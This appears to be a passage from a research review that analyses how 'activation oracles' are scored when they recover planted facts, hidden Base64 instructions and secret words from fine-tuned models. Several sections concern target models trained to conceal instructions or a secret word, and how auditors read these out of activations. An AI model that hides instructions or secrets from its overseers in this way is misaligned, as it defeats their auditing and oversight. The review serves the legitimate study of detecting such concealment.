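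With 600 questions, the standard error on a score of 14% is about 1.4 points, so sampling noise can't explain the rise from 5% to 14%, but better guessing might. An untrained decoder may fail to give a usable answer, while training teaches it to reply briefly with something plausible, which is sometimes right.

How often a constant answer is right depends on the label frequencies, which Karvonen and colleagues don't report beyond the remark about three to five people. If every answer belonged to three to five people, a constant answer would score between 3% and 5%, about the same as the untrained decoder. But "often" allows for a few very common answers. Suppose football were the favourite sport of 40 people and the top answer for each of the other five attributes belonged to 9 people. Always giving the top answer for each attribute would then be right for 40 + 45 of the 600 questions, or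 14%.

That scenario is rather unfavourable to the oracle, because it requires one very popular answer and a decoder that picks the best guess for all six attributes. Li and colleagues' trained decoder got only about 4% from luck on their shuffled people, although its training was narrower and the people were different. The open-weight oracles therefore seem likely to be reading some information from the activations, but the published figures don't establish this.

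The result for Claude Haiku is much stronger. Giving the same answer for every person would score 35% only if the most common answer covered more than a third of the people on average across attributes, including food and drink. That seems unlikely when many answers in the pools belong to three to five people.

The reason Haiku does so much better is less clear. All of its training configurations scored within error of each other, so the extra training data that helped the open-weight oracles made no measurable difference here. Karvonen and colleagues also set up the Haiku decoder differently. They retrained all of its weights instead of a small add-on, replaced the placeholder vectors instead of adding to them, and used activations from a single middle layer. They suggest that Claude may also have absorbed the planted facts differently. The gap between 14% and 35% therefore mixes differences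 between target models with differences between decoders.

Running the control that Li and colleagues used would settle most of this. The oracle would read activations from the target model before that model was trained on the biographies, and its score would be a chance rate that includes the real label frequencies, the alias table and any matching errors. Scores for each attribute would also help, because correctly naming a rare dish is much better evidence that the oracle is reading the activations than correctly naming football.

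Bauer and colleagues reuse PersonaQA in AObench and improve the scoring by correcting for chance. However, they describe the task as questions about the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model), which doesn't match a test of biographies learned through fine-tuning. Their score may therefore not be comparable with the 14%.

### The same facts as yes/no questions

Karvonen and colleagues also test each fact with a yes/no question, such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?" Half the questions suggest the right answer and half suggest a wrong one. The oracles score higher in this format, as expected, since blind guessing earns 50%. The trained oracles clearly beat the untrained decoder on all four models, which is better evidence of their ability than the higher scores.

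Equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers don't guarantee a chance rate of 50%, because the rate also depends on how the evaluator picks the wrong suggestions. In the earlier pool, 46 of 100 people like football and nine other sports have six fans each. An evaluator could ask two questions about each person, one with the right sport and one with a sport drawn at random from the other nine.

Football appears in 46% of the questions with a correct suggestion but only 6% of those with a wrong one, because it can be wrong only for the other 54 people, and for each of them it is one of nine possible wrong sports. A decoder that ignores the activations and answers "yes" only to football is right on 46% of the questions with a correct suggestion and 94% of those with a wrong one, so its overall accuracy is 70%. An evaluator can prevent this by making each sport appear equally often as a correct and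 as a wrong suggestion. Karvonen and colleagues don't say how they chose the wrong attributes.

Surprisingly, the target models got over 80% of the planted facts right when asked open questions in the style of their training texts, but only about 55% on the yes/no questions. The yes/no score is 0.10 after correcting for guessing, so anyone who had run only that test would have concluded that the models had learned very little.

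The training data may explain this. The target models were trained to write a biography after seeing a name, so they learned to produce "hockey" at the right point in a text about Maria Silva. They weren't trained to judge whether a suggested sport was correct. Some may also have been biased toward one of the two answers, as Bauer and colleagues found for decoders based on Qwen. A constrained format usually makes the task easier, but it can still understate what a model has learned.

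Karvonen and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the facts may not be robustly present in the activations, which would explain some of the oracles' poor performance. But the Llama and Qwen oracles did better on the yes/no questions than the target models they were reading. If that lead isn't due to guessing, the activations contained information that the target models failed to use in this format, so the target models' 55% is not an upper limit for a decoder.

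Decoders can rank differently on the two formats. While tuning the oracle for Claude Haiku, the researchers found that changing the learning rate (how strongly each training example alters the weights) sometimes raised the yes/no scores and lowered the open-ended scores, or the reverse. An evaluator who chose the learning rate using yes/no questions alone might get an oracle that is worse at stating answers.

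### When a model extracts the answer before grading

An alias table is a fixed list that anyone can inspect. Evaluators sometimes have a language model clean up answers longer than a word or two instead, as Karvonen and colleagues do in a test called the secret side constraint. The target model receives an ordinary request and a hidden instruction, such as to reply in Polish. The instruction is written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model follows the instruction but has learned never to reveal it, and the decoder has to identify it.

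The test comes from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's version, a separate model makes five guesses at the instruction, GPT-4 scores how close each guess's meaning is to the real instruction, and only the best score counts. Taking the best of five is a milder form of the any-of-32 rule for Patchscopes.

The grading is designed for a phrase of three to five words, but the oracle tends to answer in conversational sentences, so Karvonen and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to extract the phrase from each answer. For example, it reduces an answer explaining that the exact translation of the constraint is "You should not reveal any secrets" to those six words. They give GPT-4.1 only the oracle's answer, not the real instruction, so it can't adjust the phrase to match the instruction.

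Extracting the instruction with GPT-4.1 involves choices that lower-casing does not. If the oracle's answer contains two possible instructions, GPT-4.1 has to keep both or pick one. If the answer is that the instruction might be to write in capitals, the extracted phrase may lose the "might". When the answer has no content, GPT-4.1 is supposed to return a short description, such as "a statement in english". If the real instruction was to reply in English, a grader that looks for similar meaning could give that phrase credit, even though the oracle was only describing the language of the hidden message.

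The oracle scored 59% on this test, against 52% for the best earlier method that reads the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues don't give a score without the extraction step, so we can't tell how much of the seven-point lead comes from it. Grading the raw answers as well as the extracted phrases would show how much the step matters. The earlier method was also allowed five guesses, while the oracle seems to have had one answer per prompt, which would put the oracle at a disadvantage.

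A low score may also reflect limits in what the target model has learned, as with the invented people. According to one reply in an online discussion of Karvonen and colleagues' results, the target model scores only about 50% at following hidden instructions it did not see in training, compared with about 15% for an untrained model. When the target model fails to decode an instruction, its activations may not contain the full answer for the oracle to read.

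## Twenty secret words: the same decoders graded on free text and on a list

A blind guesser's exact score on PersonaQA is unknown, because some answers are more common than others and the counts are unpublished. A test with twenty secret words avoids this problem because each word is the right answer equally often. Torrielli and colleagues graded the same decoders on this test in two answer formats, using the same activations and questions, so any difference between the two scores comes from the format.

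### A model that hints at a word

The test is based on Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without saying it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned twenty copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, each on a different secret word. They drew the words from a list of common English nouns and used only those that are a single token for Gemma. The words are moon, snow, jump, smile, ship, chair, flag, salt, green, dance, book, gold, cloud, flame, leaf, blue, wave, clock, song and rock.

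A second Google model wrote the training conversations, in which a user asks for hints or makes wrong guesses but never guesses the word. The conversations could not contain the secret word or a variant such as "moons", and a program checked for this. The target model therefore has to infer the word from the hints. After training, the model whose secret word was "moon" introduced itself as "a solitary traveler in the night sky".

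Hints like that reveal a lot about the secret word. When Cywiński and colleagues showed one reply at a time to a separate language model and asked for a single guess, it was right 54.5% of the time. Someone who can chat with the target model may not need a decoder. The decoder, by contrast, has to name the word from activations that the target model computes while reading a prompt, before it has written any hint.

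Even then, a right answer doesn't prove that the activations contain the word itself. They may already encode that the target model is about to mention the night sky, and the decoder may infer "moon" from that. Some evidence that the word itself is present comes from the logit lens, a method that applies a model's output layer to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the most probable words. While one of the target models was giving hints about "smile", the logit lens gave that word a high probability at around layers 30 to 37 of 42. But the Gemma-2-9B decoder that Torrielli and colleagues tested reads layer 10, which is much earlier.

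### 6,000 samples for each decoder

Torrielli and colleagues tested four activation oracles. Karvonen and colleagues released two of them, for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The third is a community oracle for Gemma-3-27B, trained with the same recipe. Torrielli and colleagues trained the fourth themselves, for Qwen3.6-27B. For the two larger models, they also had to fine-tune forty new target models to keep the secret words, using the Taboo conversations mixed one to one with ordinary chat.

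Each sample combines a secret word, a context prompt and a question. The target model reads the context prompt, for example "Hint me". The decoder then receives the activations of the last ten tokens at one layer, along with a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" The 20 words, 100 context prompts and 3 questions give 6,000 samples for each decoder.

Accuracy depends heavily on the layer the activations come from. The Qwen3.6-27B decoder scored only 6% on activations from halfway through the target model, so Torrielli and colleagues used a layer three quarters of the way through. For three of the four decoders, they picked whichever of the three trained depths was most accurate in a trial on the same twenty words, which an auditor who doesn't know the secret couldn't do.

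### The two grading rules

In the free-text version, the decoder can write anything. The grader searches the output for the twenty candidate words and treats the first one it finds in the text as the decoder's answer. The sample is correct if that answer is the secret word. Outputs that contain none of the twenty words, including empty outputs, count as wrong.

So even the free-text score depends on the list, which lets the grader skip an opening like "The secret word is". The rule also limits each output to one answer, so "a ship, or perhaps a wave" counts only as "ship", whereas a containment match would accept it for either word. Both rules ignore negation, so "not the moon" counts as "moon".

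The grader has no alias table, so a decoder that writes "stone" for rock, "boat" for ship or "fire" for flame gets no credit. Whether inflected forms count depends on how the search works. Torrielli and colleagues describe a search that respects word boundaries when they locate an answer's tokens, and if the grader uses the same search, "rocks" and "waves" are wrong too. A search that ignored word boundaries would accept both, but it would also find "rock" in "rocket" and both "flag" and "ship" in "flagship". Neither search would accept "dancing" for dance.

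The published accuracies count "boat" and "yes" as equally wrong, although a decoder that writes "boat" has presumably extracted something useful from the activations. Checking the wrong answers against a short list of synonyms for each secret word would show how many are near misses.

Forced choice here means scoring, so the program adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each of the twenty words. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. For a word w made of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, the result is the logarithm of

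P(w) = p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) · …

The program then divides each P(w) by the sum over all twenty words, and the word with the largest share is the answer.

No factor can exceed 1, so an extra token can never raise P(w). Suppose a model splits "flame" into "fl" and "ame", with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.50. The word then gets 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.010, which is below the score of "flag" if "flag" is a single token with a probability of 0.015. The decoder would write "flame" exactly that often, so the lower score is not unfair to longer words. The 0.02 for "fl" also includes the probability of writing "flower" or "flight".

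Averaging the log probabilities over the tokens instead would overcorrect. "Flame" would then score √0.010 = 0.10 and beat "flag" only because "ame" is easy to predict after "fl". The choice should matter little for Gemma 2, where every secret word is one token, but other models may split some of the words.

Summing also counts only one written form of each word, so it misses any probability on "Moon", "moons" or a synonym. Some words are also more likely answers than others whatever the activations contain, as "book" is compared with "flame" for most questions. This can lower the decoder's score on rarer words, but it can't raise the chance rate.

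### Why blind guessing cannot beat one in twenty

Suppose the decoder receives no activations. Its input is then a layer number, ten placeholders and a question, and these are the same whichever word is secret. Let q(w) be the probability that the grader records w as its answer. Since the input doesn't depend on the secret word, q(w) doesn't either. Each word is the right answer in one twentieth of the samples, so the expected accuracy is

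Σ (1/20) · q(w) = (1/20) · Σ q(w) ≤ 1/20

The last step holds because the grader records at most one of the twenty words per output, so the q(w) add up to at most 1. In forced choice they add up to exactly 1, so the expected accuracy is exactly 5%, but in free text it can be lower.

Bias in the decoder cannot raise this rate. If it always answers "moon", it is right on 300 of the 6,000 samples, or 5%. If it answers "moon" half the time and "secret" the other half, it gets 2.5%, because "secret" is never the correct answer.

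The same argument applies to a language model that reads only the context prompt as text, since each of the 100 prompts appears equally often with every word. The constant-answer baseline, the run without activations and the text-only baseline are therefore all limited to 1/k, which is rare in tests of decoders. However, a model that reads the target's reply can do far better, as the 54.5% from hints shows.

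The limit would not hold under a containment match, where a decoder could recite all twenty words and be right every time.

### Accuracy in the two formats

The main comparison is between the first and last columns. For the two middle columns, the decoder answers each question twenty times with some randomness. In one, the most frequent answer is graded. In the other, the sample counts as correct if any of the twenty answers is the secret word, as in the Patchscopes test.

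| Decoder | Free text, one answer | Free text, most frequent of 20 | Free text, any of 20 | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 40.2% | 56% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 22.5% | 36% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 21.9% | 44% | 59.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 42.9% | 54% | 55.0% |

Every score is far above 5%, although that limit doesn't apply to the any-of-20 column, where the decoder gets twenty answers. Forced choice is more accurate than a single free-text answer for all four decoders, and more than doubles the accuracy of two. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the gain to generic words such as "secret", which take probability away from the right word in free text but are not on the list.

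Luck explains very little of the gain. Correcting for a chance rate of 5% lowers the forced-choice scores by only about two points, for example from 64.6% to 62.7% on Qwen3-8B. Luck adds even less to the free-text scores, because the decoders hardly ever name a wrong candidate. On Qwen3-8B, only about 2% of the wrong answers, roughly 70 samples, name one. Blind guessing would produce nineteen wrong candidates for every right one, so probably about four of the nearly 2,500 correct answers were lucky.

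The format also changes which decoder scores best. Gemma-2-9B is last in free text and second in forced choice, while Gemma-3-27B drops from first to third. The gap between the best and worst decoders shrinks from about 22 points to 11. Neither order is a controlled comparison of the decoders, because each decoder reads a different family of target models.

Some of the free-text failures are empty outputs, which the Qwen3.6-27B decoder returns 14% of the time. Excluding them would raise its accuracy from 23.4% to about 27%, which is still only half its forced-choice score.

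### Twenty words carry less evidence than 6,000 samples

Torrielli and colleagues also publish the accuracy for each secret word, scoring the most frequent of twenty answers. It ranges from 0% for "wave" and "song" on Gemma-2-9B to 83% for "moon" on Qwen3-8B. The table shows six of the words. Its last two rows are standard errors in percentage points. The first is calculated as if all 6,000 samples were independent, and the second from the spread between the twenty words.

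| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moon | 83% | 38% | 62% | 47% |
| smile | 61% | 24% | 62% | 42% |
| blue | 18% | 50% | 16% | 56% |
| rock | 12% | 17% | 9% | 59% |
| wave | 17% | 11% | 0% | 47% |
| song | 15% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| All twenty words | 40% | 22% | 22% | 43% |
| Standard error, 6,000 independent samples | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Standard error, 20 words | 4.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

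The 300 samples for "moon" all come from the same target model. Once the decoder has read "moon" from that model under a few prompts, testing a few more adds little information about how the decoder would do on a new word. For the second standard error, I divided the standard deviation of the twenty word accuracies by √20, which on Qwen3-8B gives 20.8/4.47, or about 4.6 points. The 6,000 samples give about the same precision as 110 independent questions on Qwen3-8B and 75 on Gemma-2-9B.

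With errors of this size, the free-text scores of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B are effectively tied, and so are those of the other two decoders. The gap between the two pairs is probably real. There are no published word-by-word accuracies for forced choice, but if they vary as much as the free-text ones, an 11-point range is too narrow to support most of that ranking.

A bias toward certain answers can't explain the high scores on some words. The Qwen3-8B decoder scored 83% on "moon" but rarely answered "moon" for the other nineteen words. Most words also aren't inherently easy or hard. "Rock", for example, has the lowest score on Qwen3-8B and the second highest on Gemma-3-27B. Each family has only one target model per word, so a difference between words could come from the words themselves or from chance variation in the models' training. Training several models on the same word would separate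 the two.

Torrielli and colleagues account for the shared target models by resampling the words. They repeat the analysis 1,000 times, each time drawing twenty words at random, allowing repeats, and keeping all 300 samples of each drawn word. In every resample, on all four decoders, the forced-choice probabilities separate right from wrong answers better than the free-text probabilities do. When the prompts and questions are resampled as well, this still holds in at least 98% of resamples.

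That check covers only the confidence scores, not accuracy. Still, forced choice raises accuracy on all four decoders. The smallest gain is 12 points, on a decoder whose free-text standard error is about 3, so the direction of the effect looks reliable, though its exact size does not.

### Why other papers report different free-text scores

Several papers use the same game and report quite different accuracies for activation oracles.

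| Source | Target model | Activations | Prompt to the target | Free-text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | All tokens, half depth | Demands the word | 21% |
| Torrielli and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Last ten tokens, quarter depth | Asks for a hint | 21.7% |
| Torrielli and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Last ten tokens, half depth | Asks for a hint | 41.4% |
| Bauer and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | One token | Not specified | 46.6% |

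The first two rows agree largely by coincidence, not because one result replicates the other. Both results come from the same decoder, but the tokens, layer and prompts differ. Karvonen and colleagues also wrote two questions for the decoder and report the result for the one that did better on separate validation prompts, whereas Torrielli and colleagues average over three questions.

The choice of tokens alone can change the score several times over. Karvonen and colleagues found that decoders do noticeably better on Taboo when given a single activation, taken from the token that marks the start of the model's reply. This raised the score of a decoder trained only on the LatentQA questions from 4.4% to 21.6%. They kept the full sequence for their headline result for simplicity and consistency, and because it did better on their other tests. The single activation may work better on Taboo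 because most prompt tokens carry information about the prompt's wording, while the model has to prepare its answer at the last one.

The prompt matters because the target model may not compute its secret word when it responds. It can refuse a demand for the word without computing it first, but it has to use the word to give a hint. Cywiński and colleagues give this as the reason methods that read activations do badly when the prompt demands the secret. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tried prompts unrelated to the game, and none of their decoders recovered any of the words.

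Even among requests for hints, the wording seems to matter. Torrielli and colleagues chose the layer for three of the decoders by trial, using only five context prompts. At the chosen layers, free-text accuracy in the trial was 35% for Qwen3.6-27B, 28% for Gemma-2-9B and 53% for Gemma-3-27B. With all 100 prompts and three questions, it fell to 23%, 22% and 43%, which suggests that the trial happened to use easier prompts or an easier question.

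Karvonen and colleagues compare their 21% with 4% for the best earlier method that reads the model's internals. That method passes the most probable words from the logit lens to a small language model, which makes one guess. The 4% comes from Cywiński and colleagues, who tested only three words (gold, moon and flag). The oracle's lead over the older method is unlikely to come from an easier set of words, because in the word-by-word results for Gemma-2-9B the oracle averages 39% on those three words and 22% on all twenty. However, those results use hint prompts, while the 4% comes from prompts that demand the word.

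The logit lens did much better in the first Taboo paper, scoring 16.5%. Cywiński and colleagues asked the target models for hints, counted only the lens's most probable word, and averaged over all twenty secret words. Both the prompts and the target models were easier than in the later paper. The models were fine-tuned only on the game, while the later paper mixed in ordinary chat.

A decoder's score also depends on the model it starts from. Fornasiere and colleagues trained a separate oracle starting from each Taboo model, rather than from the original model, and found that it was much worse at naming that model's own word. They attribute this to the oracle learning to ignore anything present in all its training activations. An auditor who has only the finished model, which already contains the secret, should therefore expect lower scores than those in the table.

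The 46.6% from Bauer and colleagues is closest to the 41.4% on Qwen3-8B, and the single token may account for the difference. They also report a precision of 94.3%, which is not comparable with any of these accuracies because it covers only 19.4% of the items. They ask the decoder ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. This filter makes the remaining answers much more trustworthy, but the decoder then names the secret word on only about 18% of all items, less than half as often as without the filter.

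## When a decoder picks the right word from a list but does not say it

On the twenty secret words, all four decoders did 12 to 37 percentage points better when a program scored the candidates than when they had to write an answer. The gain could come from lucky guesses, from words that the decoder can read but rarely writes, or from the list itself, which rules out every other word. The source matters because an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no such list.

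### How much luck could add

Forced choice always returns one of the twenty words, so a decoder that fails in free text can still score by guessing. If it read nothing on the samples it failed and picked at random, it would be right on one in twenty of them, and its accuracy would rise from the free-text score a to a + (1 − a)/20. This would be about 44% for Qwen3-8B, 27% for Qwen3.6-27B, 26% for Gemma-2-9B and 46% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual forced-choice scores are 9 to 33 percentage points higher.

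Torrielli and colleagues also checked which word the decoder picked under forced choice on samples where its free-text answer, such as "secret" or "password", was wrong and named no candidate. They repeated the check on a harder group, the samples where the decoder answered twenty times and never named the secret word.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
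| Wrong free-text answers that name no candidate | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forced choice finds the word in these | 40% | 39% | 48% | 32% |
| Most that blind guessing could find in these | 8.7% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 8.8% |
| Samples where none of 20 answers names the word | 44% | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| Forced choice finds the word in these | 23% | 28% | 30% | 24% |
| Most that blind guessing could find in these | 11.4% | 7.8% | 8.9% | 10.9% |

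The two rows on blind guessing follow from the counts in Torrielli and colleagues' paper, which doesn't report them itself. The 5% chance rate doesn't apply to the failures, because it assumes that each word is the right answer equally often. That is true across all 6,000 samples, but words that the decoder reads badly are overrepresented among the failures. On Gemma-2-9B, "wave" was never the most frequent of the twenty answers when it was the secret, so most of its 300 samples are probably among the 3,360 in the harder group. Always picking "wave" could then be right on almost 9% of that group.

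For a given context prompt and question, a decoder that ignores the activations picks the same word whichever of the twenty words is secret, so it is right for one of the twenty. There are 300 combinations of prompt and question, so it can be right at most 300 times. If all 300 correct picks fell in the harder group on Qwen3-8B, which has about 2,640 samples, the decoder would score 300/2,640, or 11.4%, which is the ceiling for blind guessing in that group.

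All four decoders score at least twice the ceiling on forced choice. After correcting for guessing, with the ceiling as the baseline, their scores in the harder group are 13%, 22%, 23% and 15%. So the decoders get some information from the activations even on samples where they never wrote the word.

"Never" here means in none of the decoder's twenty answers. If the decoder writes a word with probability p, the word is missing from all twenty answers with probability (1 − p)^20, which is 36% for p = 0.05 and 67% for p = 0.02. Some of the words counted as never written would have appeared in a longer run.

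Forced choice can also miss answers that free text gets right. On Gemma-3-27B, free text gets 43.3% of samples right and forced choice gets 55.0%. Forced choice recovers 32% of the free-text failures, which adds about 18 points, so only about 37 points come from samples that free text also got right. On roughly 6% of all samples, then, the decoder wrote the secret word but a different word scored highest in the forced choice. The same calculation gives a loss of about one point at most for the other decoders. One possible cause is that the decoder writes the word only after an opening phrase, while the program scores each candidate as if it were the whole answer.

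### Surface form competition

Torrielli and colleagues attribute the gain to surface form competition, an idea from research on ordinary language models. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model is more likely to write "bathtub", which is not on the list. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so any probability on "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath", and a poor option such as "puddle" can score higher. Generic answers such as "I don't know" often take a large share of the probability too.

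The invented numbers below show how this could affect a decoder when the secret word is "moon". The candidates include "book" and "moon" but not "secret" or "password".

| Word | Probability with activations | Probability without activations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| secret | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| password | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| book | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |
| moon | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 |

In free text, the decoder's most likely answer is "secret", and it writes "moon" only once in fifty tries. Forced choice removes "secret" and "password", but in this example the decoder still answers wrongly, because it gives "book" a higher probability than "moon". Yet the activations made "moon" ten times as likely and left the probability of "book" unchanged.

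Holtzman and colleagues' correction uses that comparison. It divides each option's probability by the probability the same option has without the evidence:

score(w) = P(w | question and activations) / P(w | question alone)

The option with the highest ratio wins, which here is "moon". The correction leaves the chance rate at 5%.

The correction often, but not always, helps ordinary language models. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier questions of another science test. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the correct answers to those easier questions tend to be stock phrases, which the model rates as likely even without seeing the question.

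Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found that correcting each option's score for how likely the option is to begin with helps when the model doesn't see the options in its prompt. When the model sees them and benefits from that, the correction generally lowers accuracy. Torrielli and colleagues don't make this correction and don't mention showing the decoder the list, so their forced-choice scores may be too low.

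For a decoder, the word's average probability when reading the other nineteen target models might be a safer denominator than its probability in a run without activations, because decoders can behave oddly when they get only placeholders. An auditor with a single suspicious model could use the word's probability when the decoder reads the original model from before fine-tuning.

### Generic answers are not synonyms

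Wiegreffe and colleagues define surface form competition as the probability that goes to synonyms of the options. "Bathtub" is a correct answer in different words, but "secret" is not a synonym for "moon", so the probability on "secret" doesn't count.

Synonyms seem to account for little of the drop in score when a decoder answers in free text instead of picking from a list. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, ran the same game on Qwen3-8B with five words (book, flag, leaf, moon and wave). They trained some target models to give hints and others to refuse when a user asked for the secret. A language model then judged the decoder's answers and marked close associates, such as "banner" for "flag", separately from exact hits. In 1,000 judged answers to prompts about the secret, all for models that give hints, the decoder named the exact word about 72%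 of the time, and accepting close associates raised this only to about 75%. Their decoder had an easier task than Torrielli and colleagues' decoders because it read activations from the target model's reply, which often contained a hint.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also give a test for whether synonyms could have changed a forced choice. If the total probability of everything outside the list is smaller than the winner's lead over the runner-up, synonyms can't have changed the result. With options at 0.55 and 0.35, for example, the remaining 0.10 couldn't close the 0.20 gap even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the runner-up.

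The test can't settle the cases discussed here. When the decoder's most likely answer is "secret", that word alone has more probability than the best candidate, so the total probability outside the list must exceed the best candidate's lead over the other candidates. To find how much of that total belongs to synonyms, one would have to look at the words that receive it.

### Evidence that decoders hold more than they write

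Ordinary language models show a similar gap between what they can rank and what they write. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a linear classifier to judge from a model's hidden states whether a proposed answer was correct. On 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the true answer above every wrong one, although the model never wrote it in 1,000 tries. An answer that never appears in 1,000 tries probably has less than a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one try, so 1,000 misses are much stronger evidence of unwritten knowledge than twenty.

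But the researchers had to add the true answer to the candidates by hand. They had also trained the classifier on labelled answers, so its ranking shows what someone can extract from the hidden states with training. Forced choice on the secret words, by contrast, uses only the decoder's own probabilities.

Bersia and Gaintseva found that a decoder can contain information that does not appear in its answers. They trained decoders on activations from a target model with a secret word, expecting this to make the decoders better at naming that word, but it made them worse. When the target model gave hints, the ordinary decoder named the word 94% of the time, while decoders trained on a model with the same secret named it 35% of the time. Yet a linear probe on one of the last layers of these weaker decoders picked the correct word from five options about 93% of the time.

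I don't think the probe result shows that the decoder contains the word itself. Each probe was trained and tested on examples from the same two target models per word, so it could have learned to recognise the individual models by some other trace of their fine-tuning. Bersia and Gaintseva raise this problem for their probes on the target models, and it applies equally to the probes on the decoders. Even when the target model was answering unrelated questions such as "What is 15 times 27?", the probes were right 60% to 69% of the time, against a chance rate of 20%.

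Forced choice is better evidence on this point because it involves no labelled examples that could teach the decoder that a particular trace belongs to the "moon" model. To pick "moon" more often than chance, the decoder needs information in the activations that is related to the word's meaning.

Bersia and Gaintseva's most convincing result comes from an experiment that uses neither labels nor a list. They removed the decoder's fine-tuning from six middle layers, and the probability of the secret word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3, depending on the word. Some of the information had therefore reached the decoder, but the fine-tuning had kept that information out of the answer. The test covers only 20 replies per word, but the probability rose for all five words.

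### What the list supplies

An auditor looking for an unknown secret doesn't have a list of 20 candidates. If the secret could be any of 10,000 common nouns, a 20-word list containing it narrows the search by a factor of 500 before the decoder starts, and the decoder then narrows it by a factor of 20.

Bersia and Gaintseva ranked the roughly 152,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary by how likely the decoder was to give each one as its answer. The table shows the median number of tokens ranked above the secret word, for target models they had trained to refuse.

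| Secret word | Prompt asks for a hint | Prompt demands the word | Prompt is unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 0 | 193 | 400 |
| flag | 0 | 273 | 1,165 |
| leaf | 4 | 2,915 | 2,513 |
| moon | 1 | 73 | 237 |
| wave | 2 | 572 | 293 |

When the prompt demands the word, the decoder never names it. "Moon" typically ranks below 73 other tokens, all of which an auditor reading down the ranking would have to reject first. "Moon" might still rank first on a list of twenty words, because most of those 73 tokens would not be on the list. The decoder would then get a full point under forced choice for information that an auditor without the list could hardly use.

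The auditor could instead sample several answers from the decoder and score each one. This works only if the right word is among the answers, which was true for at most 56% of Torrielli and colleagues' samples on any decoder. Even perfect selection from those answers would score below forced choice with the ready-made list, though only by a point on Gemma-3-27B. Gekhman and colleagues improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms by picking the best of many sampled answers, but they could not gain a further 40% because the models never produced the right answers.

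Candidates could also come from a search. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) give a language model a database of 26 million activations, each stored with the text around it. The model looks up activations similar to the target's and forms hypotheses from the matching texts. Words from those texts could serve as the list for a forced choice, but only if the secret word is among them.

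Banning a few generic answers, such as "secret", "word", "password" and "yes", and letting the decoder choose from the rest of its vocabulary would help separate the decoder's contribution from the list's. This would remove the generic competitors without hinting at the secret. If accuracy rose most of the way to the forced-choice score, the generic words would have been the main obstacle. If accuracy hardly changed, the forced-choice score would be mostly due to the list.

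### When the list is wrong or there is no secret

Forced choice always picks a word from the list, and its confidence is that word's share of the total probability of the listed words. Suppose the secret word is "river", which is not one of the twenty on the list. The decoder gives "wave" a probability of 0.004 and each of the other nineteen words 0.0001. Rescaled to the list, "wave" gets 0.004/0.0059, or 68%. The auditor sees a fairly confident answer, although the decoder put more than 99% of the probability on words outside the list.

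Torrielli and colleagues report that, for every decoder, the more confident half of the forced-choice answers is at least 90% correct. But the right word was always on the list, so the result doesn't show how confident the decoders would be if it were missing. They didn't test a list of closely related words or a target model without a secret. They repeated some experiments with two, five and ten secret words but reported no forced-choice scores for them.

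The test with a missing answer would need no new runs if the twenty scores for each sample were saved. The evaluator would delete the secret word, rescale the other nineteen scores and check the share of the new top word. If that share were usually much lower than the top share with the secret word present, an auditor could treat a low share as a sign that the list is incomplete. If "cloud" or "snow" often replaced "moon", the decoder would be picking up something about the sky or the weather as well as the exact word.

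The evaluator could use the original model, or a copy fine-tuned only on ordinary chat, as a target without a secret. Every word the decoder picked in a forced choice would then be a false alarm. The results would show which words the decoder picks by default and how high a confidence threshold must be to keep false alarms rare.

The closest published evidence is Bersia and Gaintseva's test with unrelated prompts, where the target model has a secret word that the prompt does not call for. The ordinary decoder never named the secret word. Its probabilities still ranked "moon" highest, followed by "wave", "book", "flag" and "leaf". The order was the same for all four ways of training the target models, which suggests that it reflects the decoder's own bias. An uncorrected forced choice among these five words would probably name "moon" or "wave" far more often than "leaf".

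An evaluator could have seen a warning in the decoder's full distribution. For the target models trained to give hints, the distribution was about as spread out as an even choice among 150 words on unrelated prompts, but only among seven when the prompt asked for a hint. Rescaling the probabilities to a list hides this difference. An evaluator could preserve some of it by reporting the list's total probability along with the winning word's share of that total. In the "river" example, these would be 0.6% and 68%.

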